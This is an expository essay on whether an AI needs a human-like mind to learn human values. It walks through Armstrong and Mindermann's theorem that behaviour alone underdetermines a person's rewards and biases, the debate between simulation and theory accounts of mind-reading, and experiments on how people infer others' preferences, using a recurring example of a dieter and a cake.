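# Does learning human values require a human-like mind?

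## What is the dispute about learning human values?

Learning human values means working out what people want or care about, as distinct from what they do. People do this for one another all day, mostly without noticing. AI researchers would like machines to do it too, since a machine can help people only if it has some idea of what would count as help. These researchers, along with the philosophers and psychologists who study how people understand each other, disagree about what a learner needs to succeed, particularly whether it needs a human-like mind.

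Suppose a dieter eats cake when alone but refuses it in company. Most people would say the dieter wants to lose weight and gives in when nobody is watching. A more cynical observer would say the dieter wants cake and also wants to look disciplined, so eating it alone is not a lapse and refusing it in company is for show. A less natural reading is that the dieter detests cake, acts sensibly around other people, and reliably picks the least enjoyable option when alone. All three readings fit the dieter's behaviour, but a friend who accepts the first should hide the cake, while one who accepts the second should leave a slice in the fridge and keep quiet about it.

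Researchers call a full description of what an agent does in every situation its *policy*. The dieter's policy includes eating cake alone and refusing it in company. A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. It roughly represents a person's *values*, meaning what the person wants or cares about. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a scale of numbers can leave out much of what motivates them. The *planner* is whatever turns wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call any pairing of a reward function and a planner that yields a person's policy a *decomposition* of that policy. The kind observer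 pairs a reward function that favours losing weight with a planner that fails when the dieter is alone with cake, while the cynic pairs one that favours cake and reputation with a planner that never fails.

The planner is easy to overlook, and engineers have often chosen one by default. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, commonly assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them, and that their mistakes are random. Suppose the dieter eats cake on each of forty evenings alone. Random mistakes are unlikely to be so consistent, so a program with this assumption will reach the cynic's conclusion that the dieter wants the cake, even though nobody decided that the cynic was right. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes of this kind lead to wrong inferences.

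People face the same problem when they attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others, an ability psychologists call *mind-reading*, or theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind*, Wellman (2024) gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker thinks at once that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she believes it is in the purse, though neither the want nor the belief is visible.

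### Two claims about what a learner needs

People often agree about what someone wants, even though the person's behaviour fits many different sets of wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that neither complete knowledge of a person's behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations can single out the right account of that person's wants and errors. They conclude that people must bring something of their own. The shared-assumptions claim is that people can answer questions like the one about the dieter only because they share *interpretive assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and how they tend to err. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". Two examples are that dieters usually do want to be thinner and that temptation grows when nobody is looking.

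A later essay by Stuart Armstrong, *Humans interpreting humans*, uses deliberately obvious examples: somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and somebody drunk is less rational than usual. Hardly anyone would dispute either statement, and Armstrong takes this as a sign that people's models of each other, and of themselves, are very similar. He describes the limits of this similarity in *Is my result wrong*. People's empathy works well in typical situations but would start to fail on people who had altered their own minds at will, or on strange new beings such as AIs. It also varies somewhat between people and cultures, so two honest observers may still disagree about the cake.

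The most contentious part of the claim is Armstrong and Mindermann's view that nobody learns the shared assumptions from observation. A critic may reply that children also listen to people explain what they want and why. The defence is that speech is behaviour too, and a listener needs assumptions to interpret it. For example, a dieter who says "I really don't want any" may be sincere, polite or hoping for encouragement.

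The brain-like-motivation claim concerns machines and is much stronger. According to it, an AI could answer questions about what people want only if it had something like human *motivational machinery*, the brain systems that produce reward, drives and feelings rather than those that learn and predict. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes such machinery as a "steering subsystem", which in humans directs attention to other people's faces, voices and behaviour, and in some birds helps the young imprint on a parent. In *Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, compares such instincts to the dull, specific rules in business software, except that they are encoded in the genome and serve the needs of one species. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he proposes that many social instincts depend on a mechanism in which noticing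 someone else's feeling triggers a fast, involuntary feeling in response, such as a warm glow at a rival's suffering.

Byrnes's mechanism would explain why people react to each other's feelings as they do, but that alone doesn't mean a machine needs a human-like mind to learn human values. Somebody could accept the whole mechanism and still think a machine might find out by other means that the rival is suffering. The argument also needs a view about how mind-reading works to get from a theory of human drives to a requirement on machines.

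### Simulation and theory

One view is that people read other minds by *simulation*, running their own mental processes as if in the other person's place. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal both proposed this in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an influential defender soon afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) uses the example of a chess player predicting her opponent's move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making to choose a move without acting on it, and attributes that choice to the opponent. An observer of the dieter would imagine being on a diet, alone, with cake on the counter, and feel tempted. Much of the theory's appeal is that the brain needs to store less. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, asks why a brain would store a general theory of systems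 like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. In his version, the observer starts from the same facts and desires for both people and works only on corrections, much as video software stores only what changes from one frame to the next. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, he gives the example of predicting whether a runner in the hundred metres will go round a puddle on the track or run through it. He knows no general rule for this, so he projects his own competing desires into the situation, and the answer depends on whether it is a practice run or the actual race.

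The rival view, *theory-based mind-reading*, is that people apply general knowledge about how others think and feel, most of which they could not put into words. For example, they know that someone who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide on that action. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended a version in 1992 in which children build up this knowledge as scientists build theories, by collecting evidence and revising their guesses. Others, among them the philosopher Peter Carruthers, think a good part of it is innate. Wellman reports that preschoolers grasp early on that two people can want different things. He also reports that deaf children of hearing parents, who miss much of the family's talk about what people think and want, often do not reach until adolescence the milestones that hearing children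 reach before school. This delay would be expected if children learn the knowledge from other people, although they might also need conversation to practise simulating. On this view, an observer who has never wanted cake can learn that diets are hard and that people eat more freely unobserved, and infer the rest.

The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared theory and simulation to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can work it out from the specifications and aerodynamic theory, or build a model and test it in a wind tunnel. In simulation, one's own mind is the model. Many theorists now believe that people use both methods, and Heal gives one of the clearer accounts of when each applies. She thinks that people can use simulation to predict thinking that makes sense from the inside, such as weighing pleasure against embarrassment,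 but need knowledge to predict effects that merely happen to a person. If the dieter started taking an appetite-suppressing drug, an observer could not work out its effects by imagining them. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (2022) draws a similar line between "hot" mind-reading, which relies on one's own motivations, and "cold" mind-reading by intellectual inference, and adds that neither strategy is purely one or the other.

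The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulating something still relies on a theory of it, since anyone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind will imagine whatever her knowledge of physics supplies. Heal and Goldman agreed about bridges but not about people, because one person can run in herself a process like the one another person is going through. Simulation without theory therefore works only between minds that are alike in the relevant respects. A machine with no appetite or embarrassment is in roughly the same position with a dieter as Dennett's pretender is with the bridge, so it would have to rely on a theory of dieters.

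If simulation were the only way to find out what people want, a machine would need wants like theirs, and the brain-like-motivation claim would follow. Few simulation theorists say it is the only way. Two who don't, Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, accept that someone who knows that Little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can deduce that he is happy. It is still unclear how well such inference works in more complicated cases, such as a dieter's divided feelings.

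### Four senses of "human-like"

Part of the trouble is that "human-like" can mean at least four things in the claim that a learner of values must be human-like.

- *The same assumptions.* The learner expects of people roughly what they expect of each other, for example that a dieter who eats in secret will regret it. Where it got these expectations does not matter.
- *The same concepts.* The learner sorts the world as people do, into temptations, lapses, promises and pretences, and not merely into calories eaten and persons present. The kind observer and the cynic share these concepts and still disagree about the dieter.
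- *The same process.* The learner simulates: it reaches its verdict by running its own decision-making on the other's situation.
- *The same motives.* The learner itself likes sweet things, dreads disapproval and wishes it were thinner, or has drives close enough to these.

According to the shared-assumptions claim, a machine needs the same assumptions as people, and probably enough of the same concepts to express them. It doesn't need the same process or motives, since an expectation such as "people eat more freely in private" can be stored in a brain circuit, a textbook or a line of code. According to the brain-like-motivation claim, a machine needs the same motives as people, usually on the ground that mind-reading depends on them. Sharing only the process would not be enough and might do harm, since a machine that simulated people faithfully but used its own, quite different wants as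 input would attribute those wants to everyone it met.

### Predicting, saying and valuing

It is also easy to confuse predicting what someone will do with identifying what they value. A bakery with good sales records could forecast the dieter's purchases to the slice, but the records do not settle whether the dieter regrets them or what the dieter values. Armstrong and Mindermann take the extreme case of a learner that knows a person's policy perfectly. It can predict every action and has nothing further to gain from watching, but it still cannot tell which reward function is the person's own.

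Learning human values can also mean *valuing them oneself*, or caring whether another person gets what they want. This is separate from understanding what they want. A con artist can know exactly what a victim wants without wishing them well, and a grandmother can wish her guest well while pressing on them a second slice of cake they don't want. Some people hope that a mind with a brain-like design would come to care automatically. They reason that its own happiness resembles another person's, so if it finds the first motivating, it should come to find the second motivating too. The essay *Against empathy-by-default* rejects this, arguing that the two situations are not that similar and that brains routinely attach quite different feelings to situations with something in common. Pleasure at a rival's suffering shows that understanding can occur without caring, since it depends on reading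 the rival's feelings correctly.

The claim that learning human values requires brain-like motivation is more plausible for some kinds of learning than for others. It looks implausible if learning means predicting people's choices, since sales records can be used to predict what people buy. If learning means coming to hold the values, the learner needs motives of some kind almost by definition, but that doesn't establish that they must resemble a brain's. The main dispute is whether a learner needs brain-like motivation to say what people value.

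### Why language models made the dispute testable

For a long time the dispute had no good test case, because every skilled judge of human wants was a human, who had the assumptions, the concepts, the process and the motives together. Wellman notes that apes and monkeys also understand what others desire, but they are our relatives and have drives much like ours.

Developers make a language model in two stages, and it can learn about what people want before the developers train it to behave as they wish. In *pretraining* they train a program to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Nobody tells it what people want, but stories and advice columns are full of people wanting things, and the program can better predict the next line about a dieter in an empty kitchen if it has picked up what such people tend to do and feel. In *fine-tuning* the developers train the model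 further. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers, a second program infers a reward function from their choices, and the developers train the model to score well on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this method among those that treat human choice as the approximate pursuit of reward, which is the noisily rational assumption again.

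These models were not built with a body, a taste for sweets or a concern for reputation. If one of them can still identify what the dieter wants about as well as a person can, then human motives are not necessary for identifying what people value. Tests of language models on human choices and moral judgments therefore bear directly on the brain-like-motivation claim. They bear less directly on the shared-assumptions claim, because people wrote the text the models learned from. A model that predicts dieters will give in when alone may have picked up that assumption from the many authors who held it. Fine-tuning adds the assumptions of the people who compared the answers, so a researcher who wants to know what a model can learn from text alone has to test it before fine-tuning. Good answers also don't show how a model reached them. It might apply something like a theory of people, or learning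 to predict people well might have led it to develop an internal imitation of their wants and decisions. Its verdict on the dieter would be the same either way.

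## Why can values not be read off behaviour alone?

Engineers already infer what people want from their behaviour, and for some purposes they do it well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell started the field in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning works out how to act from a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning works out the reward function from the actions. The program guesses a reward function, computes how an agent with that function would behave, and adjusts the guess until the predicted behaviour matches what the person did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

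To compute how an agent with given wants would behave, the program needs a planner. Ng and Russell assumed an agent that always acts optimally. Most later researchers assume noisy rationality instead, which is also called Boltzmann rationality. With two options, a and b, the formula is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / [exp(βQ(a)) + exp(βQ(b))]

Here Q(a) is how good option a is for the person, counting its later consequences, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the chance of a mistake falls towards zero.

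After the dieter's forty solitary evenings of cake, such a program strongly favours the cynic's explanation. Under the formula, if refusing is better than eating by one unit and β is 1, the dieter will eat by mistake on about 27 solitary evenings in a hundred. If eating is better by one unit, the dieter will eat on about 73. Eating on all forty evenings is therefore about 2 × 10^17 times likelier if the dieter wants the cake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls noisy rationality the standard model of human decision-making and attributes its weakness to the fixed β, which treats every lapse as uniform noise.

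Some ambiguity remains even if we assume that people are rational, but most of it is harmless or can be removed. Amin and Singh distinguish these two kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change what a person prefers. Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen the person in only one environment, and observing them in a few more can remove these. Rawat and Rust report a similar proof that, for noisily rational agents, two sufficiently different environments determine the rewards up to a constant.

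These solutions work only if the observer already knows the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every method of this kind needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour. The usual models are simple, and they will always be somewhat wrong, since building a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates how much depends on the model, using agents that are still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that such an agent's results approach the best possible in the long run, the observer can infer the agent's favourite action in each situation and nothing more. If the observer assumes noisy rationality instead, the observer can estimate the whole reward function and bound the error.

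### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without knowing a person's planner, the function that turns a reward function into a policy. They describe the person as a pair (p, R), where p is the planner and R is the reward function, with values between −1 and 1. They assume the observer knows the person's actual policy, π, perfectly, and call a pair *compatible* with the person when p(R) = π.

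Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Then p(R) = π whatever R is, so even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. The problem also arises when the inference uses probabilities, because nobody can calculate how likely a person's behaviour is, given what the person wants, without first deciding how likely each planner is.

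People who train language models meet the same problem when they ask raters to compare answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats a rater's choice as the result of three things: how good the answers are, how much attention the rater pays to their quality, and what the rater picks by default. Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 73 per cent of the time. They may find it better by one unit, or they may find it worse by one unit but have a habit of picking long answers that adds two units in its favour. Either would produce the 73 per cent. The paper proves that for any set of rewards, some set of defaults would produce the same choices, so neither a larger model nor more comparisons of the same sort can recover the rater's real opinion.

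### The dieter in numbers

A small example shows why this ambiguity can matter. A dieter, either alone or in company, can eat a cake or refuse it. The dieter eats it when alone and refuses it in company. Each row of the table is a compatible pair, meaning a reward function and a planner that turns it into exactly this behaviour.

| Reading | Alone: eat | Alone: refuse | Company: eat | Company: refuse | Planner |
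|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashamed (wants cake but is ashamed in company) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option when alone; shame wins in company |
| Weak (wants to abstain but is weak when alone) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the better option in company; temptation wins when alone |
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Always takes the better option |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Eats when alone and refuses in company, whatever the rewards |
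| Reversed | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Always takes the worse option |

The kind friend from the previous section holds the weak reading and the cynic holds the rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three rows *degenerate* pairs because each just restates the policy. In the rational reading, the reward function gives a point for doing whatever the dieter does. In the indifferent reading, the planner contains the whole policy and the dieter wants nothing. The reversed reading is the rational one with a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function, so the dieter hates doing these things and always does what the dieter hates most. The two minus signs cancel, and the behaviour is the same.

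Any pair (p, R) has a partner (−p, −R) of this kind, and the partner does not always look strange. Reversing the weak reading gives a dieter who would be better off eating cake in both situations and who makes the wrong choice in company. This differs from the ashamed reading only in its explanation, and many people would find it believable.

Suppose a helper controls what the dieter eats on two evenings, one spent alone and one in company. The helper picks a reading and does what is best according to it. The next table gives the helper's *regret*, meaning how far the dieter's total reward falls short of the best possible, for each reading that might be true.

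| Helper acts on | What the dieter eats | Ashamed is true | Weak is true | Rational is true | Indifferent is true | Reversed is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashamed | Cake on both evenings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak | No cake on either | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rational | Cake alone, none in company | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Indifferent | As before, since the helper has no reason to act | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
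| Reversed | No cake alone, cake in company | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every row contains a regret of 2, the largest possible here. Standing back has the same results as treating the dieter as fully rational, so it doesn't avoid the problem. If the helper tosses a coin each evening, the expected regret is 1 under every reading except the indifferent one, and no plan can guarantee less. Each evening is worth a point with cake under the ashamed reading and a point without it under the weak reading, so the two totals add up to 2 whatever the helper does. The best possible total under either reading is 2, so the two regrets also add up to 2, and at least one of them must be 1 or more.

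This is a simple case of the half-maximal regret bound. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved the general version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for an agent whose reward signal may be corrupted in ways it knows nothing about. They pair each reward function with its opposite and show that a policy that does well on one must do badly on the other. Whatever the agent does, its worst-case regret is at least half of the worst regret any agent could suffer. In their example, a robot gets a high reward for standing in the shower and cannot tell whether that reward or the one for baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating the unknown planner as the corruption.

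Observing a person for longer does not solve this problem. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce exactly the same records of a person, even though the person prefers a different action in each. Any procedure that relies only on the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the records are.

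When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted a draft to NIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, one reviewer thought the regret bound added little to the work of Everitt and his co-authors. The reviewer considered the simplicity result, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as their main one, the novel and important part.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any set of facts, but scientists still make progress, partly by preferring simpler theories. The indifferent and reversed readings look contrived, so one might expect this rule, Occam's razor, to eliminate them.

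Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of a thing. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short program can print it. A million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. The complexity of a pair (p, R) is the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner p and the reward function R.

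They then prove two propositions. The first is that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest of all compatible pairs. Take the simplest compatible pair there is, whatever it may be. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy π. Three short additions to that program then yield the degenerate pairs:

- Add a planner that always puts out π, with a reward of zero for everything.
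- Add a reward function that gives 1 for following π and 0 otherwise, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward.
- Put a minus sign on both halves of that last pair.

Each degenerate pair is thus at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair possible. The second proposition is that any pair (p, R), including the true one, is about as complex as (−p, −R), since negating both parts turns one into the other. Even if the true account of the dieter were the simplest, an account with exactly the opposite values would be about as simple.

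Armstrong and Mindermann present the third part of the case only as a conjecture. They suggest that a *reasonable* pair, one that agrees with human judgments about what people want and where they go wrong, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three informal arguments for this. First, human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to get the size of each such effect right. Second, people's judgments differ. In another study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants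 and biases from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

The dieter's policy is to eat when alone and refuse in company. Reading the dieter as weak-willed adds the claim that the eating is a mistake and the refusing is not, which the policy does not contain. A full account of someone's wants and biases therefore contains more information than a full account of their behaviour. The extra information has to come from outside the behaviour, and an observer can supply it through assumptions about how to interpret it.

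The information argument is easier to follow than the original, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. Something can contain more information than a record and still be the shortest way to produce it. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe would settle both what has happened and what would have happened if things had been different, and they may well be the most compact description of what did happen. Perhaps human wants and biases are likewise the most compact description of what humans do. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, since the shortest way to write down π would be to write down the true p and R first. That would require a simple rule for extracting people's mistakes from their behaviour, and the failure to find one is evidence against it, though not very strong evidence. The NIPS reviewer also objected that the draft lacked support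 for this step, and raised the paper's score after reading an explanation. The conjecture matters less than it may seem, because even if it is false, the reversed pair is only a few symbols longer than the true one, which is a thin margin for deciding what somebody wants.

Another objection is that complexity depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the one-character program "0" stands for the true account of human wants, and every other account takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and prove their propositions only for "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs, such as attaching a zero or searching a list for its largest number, add at most a small number of characters, c. How to define a reasonable language in general is an old unsolved problem. The NIPS reviewer complained that if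 c is large, a vast number of pairs will count as "among the simplest", and the result will not mean much. But any ordinary programming language performs these operations in a line or two. Choosing an unusual language because it makes the right answer short would be building the answer in by hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann also tried other definitions of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the degenerate pairs, according to a proof they only sketch. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the three pairs above, but could still allow others that treat the person as rational in some situations and indifferent in the rest.

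### Is a preference a fact about a person?

Veedrac, a commenter on an AI safety forum, accepted that simplicity cannot separate (p, R) from (−p, −R) but doubted that this applies to human beings. Veedrac argued that people are physical creatures, and that a creature that competently pursues good outcomes might be much simpler than one that pursues bad outcomes and incompetently gets good ones. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that a creature's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world.

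Armstrong borrows the idea of a stance from Daniel Dennett, who described how people predict a chess computer or a neighbour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Armstrong instead uses the stance to find out what someone wants in order to provide it. He thinks people naturally see each other as seeking good things, somewhat clumsily, because evolution equipped them to model others on themselves. Similarly, an angry Thor seemed a simple explanation of lightning to people who already had a model of anger, although a theory of electromagnetism is much shorter to write down from scratch. A superintelligent AI without that evolved equipment could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong."

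Veedrac argued in the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that he does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies it has made a factual error. He compared reward functions to temperature scales. A scale can run upwards or downwards, and neither direction is simpler, but that doesn't make heat a matter of opinion. He added that people are not randomly chosen programs, and that a proof about mathematical functions needs further argument before it applies to them. Armstrong maintained that a generic outside observer would not credit people with any particular preferences. He conceded that people have preferences "in a subjective sense", which they can define using their own empathy and self-reflection, and said this was enough for his purposes.

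The two positions are closer than they appear. Veedrac's strongest evidence is the experience of pleasure and pain, which is not part of a policy as Armstrong and Mindermann define it. There could be facts about what people want, as he argues, that are not in their behaviour, as they argue. The thermometer comparison slightly helps their case, because someone who finds an unlabelled thermometer has to learn from elsewhere which end is hot. Similarly, an observer who examined the dieter's brain and found a state that accompanies cake could settle what the dieter wants only by already knowing that the state was enjoyment and that people generally want what they enjoy.

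None of this matters for ordinary science. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong considers general relativity and a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No observation will change the odds between them. Nobody has to choose between the two theories, since either will do for making predictions, whereas the helper with the cake does have to choose.

### What the theorem leaves open

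The regret bound covers the worst case, not how badly a helper with a sensible guess will usually do. Anyone familiar with dieting would find some readings of the cake example more likely than others. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* cautions that proving passive records can leave a preference undetermined does not prove that nobody can learn preferences, and this applies equally to Armstrong and Mindermann.

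A few assumptions can also rule out many of these readings. If the helper assumes that the dieter wants something, and wants the same thing in both situations, it can reject the rational, reversed and indifferent readings. One further assumption, such as that dieters would like to be thinner, leaves only the weak reading. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something like this. They expect to find a workable set of assumptions between noisy rationality, which assumes too much because it ignores systematic bias, and simplicity, which assumes too little. Whether anyone can write down such assumptions for a whole human life, or get a machine to learn them, is a separate problem.

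The theorem also covers only what a person does, not how they decide to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a poker hand. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confident manner, that he will probably win. She makes the same call either way, but someone who could inspect her reasoning might see which calculation she had used. Doing so would still require assumptions about which parts of her reasoning represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

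Finally, the theorem does not specify where the assumptions must come from. Evolution could have built them into a brain, a parent could have taught them, or an engineer could have programmed them. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people need such assumptions too, which is how Armstrong and Mindermann arrive at the shared-assumptions claim.

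## Do people interpret each other through shared built-in assumptions?

The theorem doesn't explain why people, who constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, often reach the same judgments. A person watching the dieter has no more evidence than a machine does. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people share interpretive assumptions that are "not learned from observations".

The conclusion claims that people share these assumptions and also makes a claim about where they come from. One claim could be true without the other. The evidence that people share the assumptions is that observers agree. Two observers who each picked a reward function for the dieter at random would almost never pick the same one, so even rough agreement needs explaining.

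In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong argues that people interpret each other similarly because the easiest solution for evolution was to give them the same type of machinery for assessing each other, and to let them reuse on other people the machinery with which they assess themselves. So when a dieter eats cake, the dieter, a friend and a stranger tend to explain it in similar ways. From this, Armstrong draws a further interpretive assumption that one person's picture of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality.

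Armstrong's example is anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay. Someone who pays more for chocolate after hearing a high number might be making a mistake, or might simply enjoy paying sums close to the last number they heard. Both explanations fit the same purchases. Armstrong agrees that the second is ridiculous, but says it seems so only because we are picturing a human. He thinks researchers often unknowingly rely on the same intuition when they adjust a formal model until the agent in it seems sensible. They are then projecting their own judgments of human rationality onto the agent.

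Armstrong later called this equipment an "empathy machine" and used it to explain why so many people find the theorem hard to believe. Working out that a friend is ashamed usually helps people predict what the friend will do next, so a successful prediction feels like proof that the shame was real. Armstrong explains this by proposing that people's goals, their ideas about their own rationality and their expectations of others evolved together. Apparently, it was easier for prediction to evolve from people's own goals than as a separate system. Neither essay tests this hypothesis.

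### How much do people agree?

Armstrong's examples of agreement are easy ones, such as the red-faced man who punches you, or somebody who confides an intimate secret and so probably trusts you. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, measured agreement on harder questions. They gave 85 Carnegie Mellon students 47 cards each. Each card showed one or more options and which one somebody had chosen. The chosen option always included an item called X. For 43 of the students the items were sweets, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. For the other 42 the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and they judged the chooser's tolerance for shock X.

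The researchers compared these rankings with a model that runs noisy rationality backwards. The model adds up the value of the items in each option, then uses Bayes's rule to work back from the choice to the values:

p(values | choice) = p(choice | values) × p(values) / p(choice)

Here p(values) is what the observer believed about the person's values beforehand, and p(choice) is the probability of the choice, averaged over all the tastes the person might have. Someone who picks a bag of four sweets over a bag of one reveals very little about X, since almost anyone would do the same.

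In a simplified version from the paper, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, and the observer starts out giving 1 a probability of 0.6. The observer's initial estimate of X's value is therefore 1.40.

| The person takes | The person leaves | New estimate for X |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A or B, in separate bags | 1.56 |

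In the top row the person would have got X either way, so the estimate does not change. In the bottom row the person gave up two alternatives to get only X, which is the best evidence of the four.

The rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 means the orders are identical. The researchers did not tune the model to the data. When they removed p(choice) from the calculation, the correlation for sweets fell to −0.51.

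An average hides differences between people, so it is more useful to know how closely each student's ranking matched the group's average ranking. After the researchers excluded five outliers, the mean correlation was 0.90 for sweets and 0.76 for shocks. Some of the students ranking shocks seem to have used different criteria from the rest. For 21 of the 39 remaining in that group, a rule based on a single feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks accepted, matched their rankings at least as well as the full model did. People can therefore reach similar verdicts through different steps.

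In another experiment, Jern and colleagues asked whether people expect others always to choose what they like best. If so, seeing someone pick X over A several times should add nothing to seeing it once. Thirty online participants thought the repeated choices did add information, and their judgments in all eight comparisons fit the assumption that people sometimes choose something they like less.

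These students evidently shared an assumption about the planner, roughly the one that engineers build into their programs. But noisy rationality leads to the cynic's conclusion about the dieter, while most people side with the kind friend, so people must be using further assumptions when they think about cake and company. Experiments with sweets labelled by colour deliberately leave these assumptions out. Jern and colleagues point out that in real life observers would expect most people to like cookies more than aubergine, and that where such expectations come from is an open question. One possibility they mention is that people start from their own tastes.

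Agreement also depends on the kind of assumption. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, note that some assumptions come from how people generally understand minds, and seem too trivial to state. Others, such as the rule that moral values matter more than matters of taste, settle conflicts between a person's own wants. The dieter's case needs the second kind. The friend and the cynic may well agree that the dieter feels drawn to the cake and also wants to be thin, but they disagree about which want should count.

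People often disagree about which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Judgments also differ between cultures. Even in easier cases, a commenter on *Humans interpreting humans* observed, two people may agree that a man is angry but disagree about whether this is a friend's passing tantrum, a threat to kill or a joke.

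Armstrong and Mindermann use people's disagreement as evidence that a reasonable account of a person must be complex, and their agreement as evidence that people share assumptions. These claims are consistent if people share the broad outline and differ over the details. The argument needs only a shared outline, since even that contains far more than can be learned from behaviour alone. But the shared assumptions may then not be enough to settle the hard cases, where a helper most needs guidance.

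### Does "not learned from observation" mean innate?

The theorem concerns an observer who sees only what the person being judged does. People have at least two other sources of information, so the theorem does not establish that assumptions "not learned from observations" are present from birth.

One is their own minds. The dieter's friend has probably noticed their own regret after eating something alone. That regret is not part of anybody's observable policy, but it gives the friend some knowledge of one person's wants and lapses, which the friend can extend to the dieter by assuming that other people are roughly similar. This one built-in assumption, combined with years of noticing one's own reactions, could therefore replace a long list of built-in assumptions, though imperfectly, because people are also poor judges of themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the *bias blind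 spot*, people's tendency to overlook their own biases.

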